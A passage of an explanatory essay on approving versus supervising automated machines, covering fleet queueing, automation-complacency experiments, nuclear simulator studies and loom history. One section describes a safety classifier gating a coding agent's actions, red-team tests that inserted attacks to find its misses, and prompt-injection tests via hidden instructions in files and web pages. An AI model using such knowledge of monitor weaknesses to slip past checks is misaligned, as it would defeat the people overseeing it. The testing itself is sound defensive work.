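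Crandall and Cummings then checked whether four published methods could have predicted this limit from timings with a single team size, and none did so consistently. The original formula predicted a higher limit when the timings came from larger teams. People with only two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened neglect time and made the robots seem to need more attention than they did. The formula's predictions fell in the right range only when the timings came from teams of six or eight robots, which were already at or past the limit. The version that included waiting time predicted similar limits from every team size, but they were too low.

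A company that tests two robots per person and puts the timings into the original formula is therefore likely to underestimate how many robots each person could manage. Engineers still use the formula to choose fleet sizes. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for controlling drones, found that each drone went about 263 seconds between interactions. Replanning a route took 51 seconds, manual control 38 and a take-off 5. With those times, the formula gives a limit of roughly 9 to 12 drones, which still has to be checked against what operators can do.

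### Calls that arrive at random

Three people may not be enough for the delivery fleet, even though it needs only 2.5 on average, because calls for help arrive unevenly. If each robot calls once every two hours, the fleet makes 50 calls an hour, but some ten-minute periods will have three calls and others fifteen. Staff cannot use the quiet periods to answer later calls.

The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a caller has to wait. Let *L* be the load (here 2.5 people) and *N* the number of staff. Each possible number of calls in progress, *k*, that is less than *N* gets a weight of *L*ᵏ/*k*!, where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. The situations in which all staff are busy have a combined weight of (*L*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *L*). The chance of waiting is this combined weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

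With three staff, the weights for zero, one and two calls are 1, 2.5 and 3.125, which add up to 6.625. The weight for "everyone busy" is (2.5³/6) × 3/0.5, or 15.625. The chance of waiting is therefore 15.625/22.25, about 70%. The average wait is that chance times the length of a call, divided by *N* − *L*, which is 0.70 × 3/0.5 = 4.2 minutes.

| Staff on duty | Share of time busy | Calls that wait | Average wait, all calls |
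|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 4.2 minutes |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 0.6 minutes |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 9 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 5% | 2 seconds |

A fourth person cuts the average wait by about 85%. About one call in forty still waits more than five minutes, which at 50 calls an hour happens more than once an hour. A long wait only makes the delivery late if the robot parks on the pavement, but it creates a hazard if the robot stops in the middle of a crossing.

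The formula assumes that calls arrive at the same rate however many robots are waiting, but a stopped robot makes no new calls. Factories have long dealt with this version of the question, known as the machine interference problem, in which a few workers tend a fixed number of machines that stop at random. *A survey of the machine interference problem* (Haque and Armstrong, 2007) describes a growing use of queueing methods to solve it. *Queueing Theory Applied to Machine Manning* reports that one high-volume plant saved $575,000, about a fifth of its labour costs, in the first year after using such a model to assign workers to machines.

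For the delivery fleet, accounting for stopped robots lowers the estimated average wait from 4.2 minutes to about 2.8 with three staff, and barely changes it with four. The average number of robots waiting for help is about 2.3 with three staff and 0.5 with four. The fourth person therefore keeps nearly two more robots working, which the company can weigh against that person's wage.

Larger fleets need proportionally fewer people, because busy spells in one part of the fleet coincide with quiet ones elsewhere. A fleet of 1,000 such robots generates enough work to keep 25 people constantly busy, and 28 staff would keep the average wait below half a minute. That is 36 robots per person, compared with 25 when four people look after 100. The ratio improves by more than 40% without any improvement in the robots or the staff, so ratios from fleets of different sizes are weak evidence of whose machines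 are more capable.

### Many machines calling at once

All these figures depend on the robots getting into trouble independently. A faulty map update or a lost mobile network can stop many of them at once. If 20 robots call together, four staff spending three minutes on each call need 15 minutes to help them all, and the last four robots wait 12 minutes for help. The other 80 robots make about ten more calls in that time, so the queue would take about half an hour to clear.

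If such an event happened once a day, it would add only 20 calls to the usual 1,200, raising the daily average by less than 2%. But to start helping every robot within three minutes, the company would need ten people on duty, and on an ordinary day they would be busy only a quarter of the time.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle objects, calculated that one person supervising ten of its robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It based the estimate on trials with a single robot and cautioned that such averages set no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. The study proposed staggering the robots' work so that fewer need help at once. This should spread out routine calls, but it would not help with a fault that stops every robot at the same time.

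A single machine can also create a burst of work. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a remote support centre for driverless cars in which a computer simulates several ways a difficult situation might develop and sends each to a different person. One car's request then arrives as a batch of tasks, and the centre needs enough people for the batch as well as for the average load. The paper still finds remote support much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

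When several robots' problems have the same cause, one fix sometimes works for all of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, points out that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time per robot and so raises fan-out. If an operator could return all 20 delivery robots to yesterday's map with one command, an hour of work would take a few minutes. This works only if the operator can tell that the robots have the same problem.

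### Failures that no machine reports

A delivery robot whose camera has slipped may keep driving and leave parcels at the wrong doors without ever requesting help. Staffing calculations count it as a robot that needs no attention. Poor fault detection can make a fleet look easier to staff, since a robot that fails to detect half its faults requests help less often and appears to have a longer neglect time.

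Someone has to spend time looking for these failures. Checking each of the 100 robots for 10 seconds every minute would take 16.7 people, as many as approving every decision. Checking each robot once an hour would take one person only 17 minutes of each hour, but a fault would go unnoticed for half an hour on average.

An experiment at Coventry University in England suggests that continuous watching is similarly demanding. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, asked 24 people to monitor between three and nine simulated cars and hand any that needed help to a separate remote driver. People monitored best with five to seven cars. With only three, they often called for help that a car did not need. The researchers reported that people could cope with brief surges to nine without significant decline, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can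 one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) described a considerable drop at nine.

If each person watched five to seven machines, the delivery fleet would need 15 to 20 people, compared with the four who could answer its calls. The comparison is loose, because each simulated car presented a doubtful situation about every ten minutes and the sessions lasted only 15 minutes. Still, it suggests that most of the saving from supervision comes from letting people stop watching until a machine calls them.

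Even people who were watching relied heavily on what the cars reported. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a further analysis of the experiment, found that participants intervened 92% of the time when a car asked for help and stayed out 94% of the time when it did not. Most of the cars that did not ask needed no help, so the 94% is not a rate of missed failures. But a supervisor who follows a car's reports this closely offers little protection when the car fails to detect its own fault.

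## Controlled experiments on approving and supervising

In a working plant, the operator's job often changes when a new machine is installed, so it is hard to tell which change affected the results. An experimenter can change only the job, or make the machine fail on purpose and record how people respond. Psychologists have mostly used such experiments to study supervision. They have found that people often miss failures in automation they are watching, although the evidence from professional operators is less clear. Approval has had less attention, but in a large 2026 experiment, people approved most of the dangerous actions they could have stopped.

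### Watching for rare events

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied how long radar operators could keep a useful watch in the 1940s. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps. They missed more double jumps after the first half-hour of a two-hour session. Bainbridge relied on this work when she doubted that operators could watch a quiet display for more than half an hour. Mackworth's participants had no automation to help them, however. A plant operator works with a machine that also monitors for trouble, and may reasonably leave some of the monitoring to it.

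Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested that situation with 40 people, who flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Its detection rate stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

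After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine caught substantially fewer of its misses than people with the changing one. The researchers called this complacency, meaning that people check a machine too little because they rely on it. The steady condition included a routine that always worked poorly, so a good record may not fully explain the result. Participants seem to have checked less once the routine became predictable, while those with the changing routine kept checking because its changes prompted them to.

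When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. A supervisor with nothing else to do may therefore watch well, at least for half an hour. But employers adopt supervision largely so that one person can look after many machines or do other work in the meantime, and Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency under those conditions. The experiment also needed enough failures in short sessions to produce usable statistics, whereas a supervisor at a reliable plant may wait months for one.

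### Taking over after a failure

Merat and colleagues describe experiments from 1979 and 1981 in which Wickens and Kessel had pilots either fly by hand or leave the flying to automation. Pilots who had been out of the manual loop took longer to notice a change in how the controls behaved and recovered less well from it.

Endsley and Kiris, whom Merat and colleagues credit with helping to formalise the idea of being out of the loop, studied decisions instead of steering. In their 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, until the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People stayed more aware under intermediate automation, which left them some part in the decisions, than under full automation. Endsley and Kiris linked the loss of awareness to a shift from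 actively processing information to passively receiving it. The same shift could affect approvers, since confirming a machine's choice may take little more thought than watching the machine carry it out.

In 2014 Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but people who had relied on more of it did worse when it failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. For example, surgeons with a highly automated navigation aid should operate faster and more accurately than surgeons with a simpler one, but cope worse if the aid makes a mistake.

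The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation and the results within each experiment, counting results as tied when their difference was not statistically significant. It then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no consistent order) to +1 (the same order). Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do best with the highest while the other two tie. All three pairs of conditions differ in automation, and two of them also differ in results. In both of those pairs, people do better with more automation, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

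| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistent an effect is but not how large. An improvement of 2% and one of 50% produce the same tau if both are statistically significant. A small experiment that misses a real effect counts as a zero.

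The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation which only gathers and analyses information with automation which also helps to choose the action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure rests on very few results, since at least two of the six experiments did not measure it. If that figure holds, approval and supervision both lie beyond the point where the meta-analysis found the largest loss, because the computer helps to choose the action whether an operator approves its recommendations or can only veto them. If an employer keeps the approval rule to preserve operators' grasp of the process, much of that grasp may already be lost.

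### Nuclear plant crews in simulators

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of these, airline pilots did better in routine flight with more automation. In another, which tested air traffic controllers, the level of automation had no consistent effect on any measure. The other two tested military personnel on simulated drones, and one found that more automation made routine performance worse. None of the four found poorer takeovers or lower awareness with more automation.

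Some of those null results are weak evidence of no effect. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, only three people used each version of the software, and the other drone experiment had six participants. With so few people, even a large effect can fail to reach statistical significance.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, ran their own test with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. A computerised procedure system guided the crews through realistic tests of the plant's pressure relief system. Crews worked manually in one condition and with increasing degrees of automation in three others. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack model predicts that it falls. Workload and the handling of failures did not change measurably. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the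 lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested their prediction, because a relief valve had failed to close while the computer guiding the crew kept working. More help from a working computer could easily improve the response to a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the computer itself stops, recommends a wrong step or fails to report that the valve is stuck.

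This objection is convincing. Jamieson and Skraaning's own 2018 table listed the crews' results under routine performance and left the column for performance after an automation failure empty. Their experiment is still useful, because valves stick in real plants and managers need to know whether automated procedures help or hinder the crew. It provides much less evidence about what happens when operators have to detect an error by the automation itself.

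The measure of awareness is also questionable. Operators had to say which process parameters were important, and Wickens and colleagues objected that someone can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They also noted that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. Crews took part in several conditions, so a crew that had dealt with one stuck valve had reason to expect another.

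Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation of four simulator studies by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), the differences in these reports were clearly significant, with a *p*-value that rounds to 0.00, while the differences in awareness were borderline, at 0.05. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the reports less weight because measured performance had not suffered. The reports addressed the disputed question more directly than the awareness test did, although operators can misjudge themselves.

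An earlier experiment with automated procedures, at a simulator run by the French utility EDF, also did not show the trade-off. Automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. But most participants were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. Judging by the reported statistics, there were only about six participants.

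In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers looked for moments when crews had lost track of events, using performance scores, video, interviews and a process expert who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the crew seemed to be in the loop. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline was absent. The experiment varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, but not the level of automation, so it could not show whether crews would have done better with less automation.

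The fourth study raises a more basic problem. "More automation" is easy to define in a laboratory with one task, but it may not correspond to any single quantity in a working plant. Experts had sorted six realistic plant scenarios from 1998 into high and low automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any classification. A control room contains many controllers, protections and programmed sequences, each of which may be active or idle at any moment. Several airlines had similar trouble, according to an aviation working group's report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote in their response on levels of automation. The airlines had defined fixed levels of cockpit automation, found that the features did not fit on a single scale, and let pilots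 choose combinations instead.

Results from other complex settings are also mixed. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that participants in a complex control task reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performed most consistently at the highest level of automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe contradictory findings about whether drivers' workload changes in partly automated cars and whether they look away from the road more.

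The results probably differ partly because some participants had other tasks to do. The nuclear crews in the 2020 study followed one procedure and had no second task, which resembles the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency. Crews also consist of several trained people who know the underlying plant and can notice each other's oversights, while a student in a laboratory usually works alone on a system learned that day. These differences suggest that supervision can work when people have time, knowledge and colleagues. It is still unknown how well such crews would catch an error by the procedure computer, because the computer worked correctly throughout the simulator experiment.

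### The 1,053-tester experiment

Someone who approves each action cannot simply stop paying attention, as a supervisor can, because the machine waits for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how much protection this gives. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts, which corresponds to level 5 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. In auto mode, a second AI system, the classifier, judges each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

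A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on their approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode.

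The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each stopped a command that the other let through, which is enough to reconstruct the full results.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline in attention that Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would exaggerate the effect of time.

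Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had performed as well as those who reached the command early, they would have caught about 180 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143. Even with shorter shifts and more breaks, testers would therefore have approved more than 80% of the dangerous commands. Requiring testers to respond did not make them read what they were approving, just as keeping a log did not make Bainbridge's operators take in the readings.

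Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most programmers, who might catch more, because they were not risking their own code and may have wanted to finish a paid task. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have helped them catch the commands.

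A check that blocked every command would have a 100% catch rate, so comparing checks also requires knowing how often each one refuses harmless commands. Anthropic does not give those figures for the testers or auto mode in the experiment. It does report that auto mode users among its business customers submit about 25% more code changes, which suggests that the check does not stop work very often. However, people who choose auto mode may have been more productive to begin with.

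The experiment also compared how people and a machine decided whether to allow each action. Nobody watched the agent run and tried to interrupt it, so the experiment did not test human supervision. The results show that approval can fail badly, but they do not show that a human supervisor would do better.

### How far the automatic check can fail

If a machine replaces a human approver, its failures need as much scrutiny as the human's. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that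 the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so misses should be rarer in ordinary use.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested what happens when a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. It ran 72 such scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded on average without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for it to improve. A comparison within OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, is more informative about automatic checks in general. Turning on its automatic reviewer cut the share of successful attacks by about 70%, from 19.03% to 5.83%.

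### Adding a person to a machine check

Wilson and colleagues report that, in the 2024 survey by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI working together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone where the AI outperformed people, and to do better where it did not. Much more capable models have appeared since the survey, but the pattern may have become more relevant because AI is now the better partner in more tasks.

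If a tester and auto mode had both checked every command in the 2026 experiment, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. To stop those six additional commands, a company would have to pay someone to answer every request.

The testers rarely caught the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their refusals had been independent of auto mode's decisions, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. Commands that were hard for the classifier to recognise were apparently hard for people too. A second reviewer is much more useful if they tend to make different mistakes from the first, perhaps because they have different information or training.

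If either reviewer can stop an action, the two together catch at least as many dangerous actions as the better reviewer alone, though they may also refuse more safe ones. They can do worse than the better reviewer when the person has the final say. Suppose users could overrule auto mode's blocks and did so for one in five of the dangerous commands it blocked. Auto mode alone would stop 937 dangerous commands, but the combination would stop only about 750, or 71% of all the dangerous commands. More accurate warnings would not help unless users also learned when to trust them.

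When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Users therefore receive fewer requests, and those are more likely to involve a real danger. That might make users pay more attention than the testers, who had to find one dangerous command among many harmless ones. But returning to manual approval could also put people, the less effective checkers, in charge of the most troublesome sessions. The experiment did not test how well people perform in either case. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is reasonable if people review a few important actions more carefully than many minor ones, but it needs separate evidence.

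### Whether poor supervision justifies approval

Human limits could explain a delay in adopting supervision if approvers prevented much more harm than supervisors. Approvers did so in the earlier storage-tank example. One valve opening in a thousand was wrong and cost $20,000, so approval was clearly worth an extra $2 per opening.

If the operator caught only 13.6% of wrong openings, as the testers did with dangerous commands, approval would prevent $2.72 of harm per opening. It would be worth its $2 cost only if a supervisor prevented less than 3.6% of the harm. At the 5% rate found late in sessions, approval would prevent $1 of harm and would not pay for itself even if the supervisor prevented none. A plant operator who knows the tank may do far better than a tester reading shell commands, so the calculation shows only how quickly the case for approval weakens when approvers stop reading.

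Even inattentive approvers can be worth paying when mistakes are costly enough. If the approver catches 5% of wrong openings and a supervisor would prevent none, approval in this example breaks even when each wrong opening costs $40,000. For an action that could destroy the plant, a small chance that the approver will refuse it may justify the cost of approval, although the plant would gain much more from an attentive approver.

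Both approving and supervising can therefore fail. Many laboratory experiments show that people supervise poorly when they have other work and the automation makes the mistake, but studies of professional crews do not establish how far this applies in a well-staffed control room. The evidence that approval fails comes mainly from one large experiment by a company with a stake in the result, although the effect was too large to be due to chance. A direct comparison would give equally trained people the same task with the same rare errors, and have half of them approve each action while the other half supervise and can intervene.

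Until someone runs that comparison, human limits are a good reason to distrust unaided supervisors, but they only weakly support requiring people to approve every action, because approving a high volume of requests relies on much the same attention that makes supervision risky. The experiments better support approval when requests are few and the approver has the time and knowledge to question them, but a rule limited to those cases would already let the machine do most of its work without approval.

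## The record of looms, process plants, metros, mines and factories

An industry can take decades to change how people work with a machine, while a laboratory session lasts only a few hours. Cotton mills, chemical plants, metros, mines and factories have all moved people from running machines to supervising them, and historians and trade bodies have recorded when many of these changes happened. One Japanese chemical plant adopted a new controller little more than a year after its first successful trial, whereas Lancashire's weaving mills took more than forty years to install automatic looms in large numbers.

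| Technology | First commercial use or trial | Later spread |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic looms, United States | 1894 | 40% of looms in New England and 50% in the South by 1914 |
| Automatic looms, Britain | 1902 | About 1% of Lancashire's looms by 1914, large numbers only from 1948 |
| AI control of a distillation column, Japan | 2022 | Formally adopted at the same plant in 2023 |
| Metro trains with no staff on board | 1981 | 9% of the world's metro length by 2023 |
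| Driverless mining trucks, Western Australia | 2008 | About a quarter of the material moved at Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines in 2017 |

The first date is only a rough guide to when a machine was ready. For example, early automatic looms could not weave the finer and more complicated cloths, so part of the delay was spent improving the loom itself.

### Looms that stop themselves

A loom passes a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread, the weft, between lengthwise threads called the warp. From the early nineteenth century, power looms did this automatically, but a plain power loom could not detect a broken warp thread and went on producing faulty cloth. A weaver had to keep watching the loom, stop it when a thread broke and repair the thread.

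Sakichi Toyoda, a Japanese inventor whose son later founded the Toyota car company, built looms that needed less watching. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* describes an 1897 power loom that stopped when the weft broke or ran out, and a 1905 model that also stopped when a warp thread broke. One weaver could then run several looms at once. Toyota regards these devices as the origin of *jidoka*, its principle that a machine should stop itself when something goes wrong, alerting a worker to deal with the cause.

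Under jidoka, a loom stops and reports the fault when a thread breaks, and it cannot restart until someone acts. The weaver is therefore on the loop while the cloth is sound and in the loop after a fault. This arrangement suits weaving because a loom can stay stopped without causing damage.

Waiting still costs output, which limits how many looms one weaver can mind. The economist James Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, models the share of time a loom spends running as

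1 / (1 + the sum of (*T* + *I*)/*M* for each kind of stop)

Here *M* is the average running time between stops of that kind, *T* is the time the weaver takes to service the loom, and *I* is the time the loom waits for the weaver to arrive. Suppose a loom needs new yarn every 5 minutes, which takes 15 seconds to supply, and a thread breaks every 30 minutes and takes 2 minutes to mend. If the weaver always arrives immediately, the loom runs 90% of the time. If the weaver has more looms and each stop waits a minute, it runs only 74% of the time. A mill owner may accept that loss if wages are high and looms are cheap.

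Devices that stopped a loom existed long before Toyoda's. British inventors patented the weft fork, which detects a missing weft thread, in 1834. Bessen found that American mills were still not using it in the late 1830s, and that most water-powered mills apparently lacked it in the 1870s, although refurbished mills had begun to fit it. Devices that detected broken warp threads required workers to pass every warp thread through an extra loop, which took time and made breaks more likely, and some mills decided that the device was not worth the trouble.

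### More looms per weaver in Lowell

An American weaver in 1902 tended seven or eight power looms and produced more than 25 times as much cloth per hour as a handloom weaver a century earlier. The number of looms per weaver rose about sevenfold, but Bessen estimates that the major inventions of the period, as mills first used them, explain only about a doubling.

Payroll records from the Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts, help explain the difference, because one of its weaving rooms kept the same 144 looms for decades. The average weaver there minded 1.8 looms in 1835 and 3.4 in 1855. Output per loom fell only slightly, from 3.9 yards an hour to 3.8, so output per weaver rose by about 80%.

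The company moved its weavers from two looms to three in 1842, during a depression. The weavers could not keep up at first, so the mill slowed the looms by about 15%. Speeds and output took about a year and a half to recover. New weavers also needed longer to reach full productivity on three or four looms than earlier recruits had needed on two, probably because they had to learn to anticipate trouble on one loom while working on another. Bessen found that small technical improvements could explain a productivity gain of 7% at most.

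*More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), the published version of Bessen's study, attributes much of the growth to more skilled workers, who spent less time monitoring the looms. Bessen also considered whether the mill had forced people to work harder. This may have contributed, but it does not easily explain why even experienced weavers needed many months to adjust.

Lowell is unusually good evidence for the organisational explanation because the weavers' job changed while the looms hardly did. Half as many weavers could have run the looms of 1835, but only after learning to manage them. A manager who judged the move to three looms per weaver by its first six months would have seen slower looms and might have gone back to two.

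### The automatic loom in America and Britain

The American firm George Draper & Sons introduced the Northrop loom in 1894. It stopped when a warp thread broke, and it replaced empty bobbins while running. Weavers on plain looms had to replace bobbins themselves 500 to 1,000 times a day. American mills had bought more than 286,000 Northrop looms by 1914. Lancashire, the centre of the British industry, then had about 805,000 cotton looms, of which at most 10,000 were automatic.

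Many historians have blamed short-sighted managers or obstructive unions for Lancashire's slow adoption of the automatic loom. Lars Sandberg, in *Lancashire in Decline* (1974), began by asking whether the loom would have been profitable there. The best American figures came from T. W. Uttley, an English visitor who compared two New England mills in 1903.

| Weekly cost of weaving 5,400 yards | Automatic looms | Plain looms |
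|---|---|---|
| Labour | $13.79 | $20.67 |
| Interest, depreciation and obsolescence | $6.94 | $2.02 |
| Total | $20.73 | $22.68 |

Automatic looms cut labour costs by a third but total cost by less than 9%, because each cost nearly three times as much as a plain loom. That saving doesn't account for their extra repairs, space and power. Sandberg estimated that American mills earned 9% to 12% a year on the additional money they spent on automatic looms, enough to justify buying them for a new mill but not scrapping plain looms that still worked well.

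In Britain, plain looms were cheaper and ran faster, and weavers' agreements limited the savings. Sandberg put the British return at about 10% if the looms ran at full capacity. At 80% capacity, which was more realistic because British firms tended to share out work in slack periods, the return fell to 6.6%. A more cautious allowance for wear and obsolescence reduced it to 3.6%. Sandberg acknowledged that the British data were very scanty. For instance, the calculation uses the number of looms weavers minded in 1936 to estimate what would have happened before 1914.

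Old buildings were not the obstacle to automatic looms in those years. Lancashire added 157,000 looms between 1903 and 1914, many of them in new weaving sheds. Sandberg calculated that, of the looms installed in new sheds for cloth suited to automatic weaving, well over 80% were plain.

The estimated return also depended on the number of looms per weaver, which employers and unions were fighting over. Until after the First World War, British unions allowed each weaver no more than four plain looms. Ashton Brothers of Hyde opened a shed of Northrop looms in 1903 and narrowly avoided a strike over workloads and pay. The weavers went on strike when the first agreement expired in 1904, and again for three months in 1908. The investment would have looked better if the weavers had agreed to mind more looms for the same pay, so resistance to the new jobs was partly why the estimated returns were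 poor.

### Toyoda's second loom and the Lancashire test

A Japanese attempt to use the Northrop loom had failed early in the twentieth century, partly because of the quality of the yarn. In the 1920s Sakichi Toyoda's son Kiichiro led the development of a loom that could replace an empty shuttle while running at full speed. *Kiichiro Toyoda and the Birth of the Japanese Automobile Industry* (Wada, 2004) describes how the team tested 30 looms until they seemed free of problems, then fitted the automatic mechanism to 200 new but ordinary looms. Breakdowns followed one after another, and Kiichiro later called the attempt "a disaster".

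The shuttle changer depended on exact timing, and ordinary looms were too imprecise for it. So the company stopped trying to sell it as an attachment and designed a complete loom, the Type G. By March 1926, 520 of them were running well in the company's experimental mill, where customers could watch. Sales began that November, and orders for more than 4,000 arrived within five months. According to the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology, one worker could run 30 to 50 of these looms.

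Demand for automatic looms grew partly because Japan was about to abolish night work in cotton mills, in July 1929. With fewer working hours, owners wanted more cloth from each hour. The law encouraged automation by changing the cost of production, but it had nothing to do with loom technology and did not settle who was liable for anything. A cluster of changes around a new law is therefore not enough to support the accountability explanation.

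Platt Brothers, an English manufacturer, bought the right to make the Type G. In 1931 the Lancashire Cotton Corporation, England's largest group of cotton mills, tested forty automatic looms from each of several makers. The Platt-Toyoda looms shook so violently that their bolts came loose. Platt's workmanship may have been at fault, since a Toyoda engineer working there reported bent shafts and misused gauges, but Toyoda's own drawings also contained more than a hundred errors.

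The Northrop loom did well in the same test, so poor reliability cannot explain why the corporation bought no automatic looms. The testers concluded that ordinary looms were still cheaper to run under Lancashire's labour practices.

Employers in the weaving town of Blackburn were meanwhile trying to get more from their existing looms by raising the usual four looms per weaver to six or eight, according to Cotton Town's *Crisis in the Industry*, a local history. Unemployment in the town was 52% in June 1930, and weavers feared for their jobs. They also objected that the extra pay did not match the extra work. A lockout and a strike followed. The 1932 settlement gave weavers about 20% more pay for minding 50% more looms, but few mills adopted it.

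Blackburn had been building automatic looms since 1903, but its mills first installed them in large numbers between 1948 and 1950. Sales were rising, weavers had become scarce, and the looms had improved. Owners often had to rebuild their sheds because the pillars stood in the wrong places for the wider machines. By then one weaver could take charge of 20 to 25 looms.

### Control rooms and alarm limits

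Chemical plants and refineries had automated most of their control loops long before they used AI. Operators once worked at long panels of gauges, each covering part of the plant. From the 1970s, computerised control systems brought the readings onto a few screens in a central room, and one operator could supervise hundreds of loops.

A large plant has too many control loops for an operator to watch. Bainbridge pointed out that operators need alarms to get to the right part of the plant quickly, but that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank develops a slow leak, for instance, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays normal. The operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall. She therefore wanted the automatic system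 to detect unusual movements of its own controls as well as readings outside their limits.

Software made alarms almost free to add, and engineers added thousands. The industry began to set limits in the 1990s, the decade when operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a flood of alarms before an explosion. A British association of companies that use industrial equipment first published the best-known guidance, EEMUA 191, in 1999. Under this guidance, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in steady running, and up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a serious upset is manageable. A later American standard, ISA-18.2, uses similar figures.

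These limits also restrict how many loops an operator can supervise. With 300 loops and one alarm every ten minutes, each loop can raise an alarm only once every 50 hours on average. With 600 loops, that interval must rise to 100 hours. Better controllers can achieve some of this increase. The rest comes from reviewing each alarm and deleting those that require no action from the operator. A plant may therefore have controllers good enough for supervision but still produce too many alarms for an operator to handle.

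People might still handle start-up in a plant with a control room, as in the plants Bainbridge described. Controllers that hold a process near its usual temperature and pressure may not suit start-up, when the process is still far from both.

### An AI controller on a distillation column

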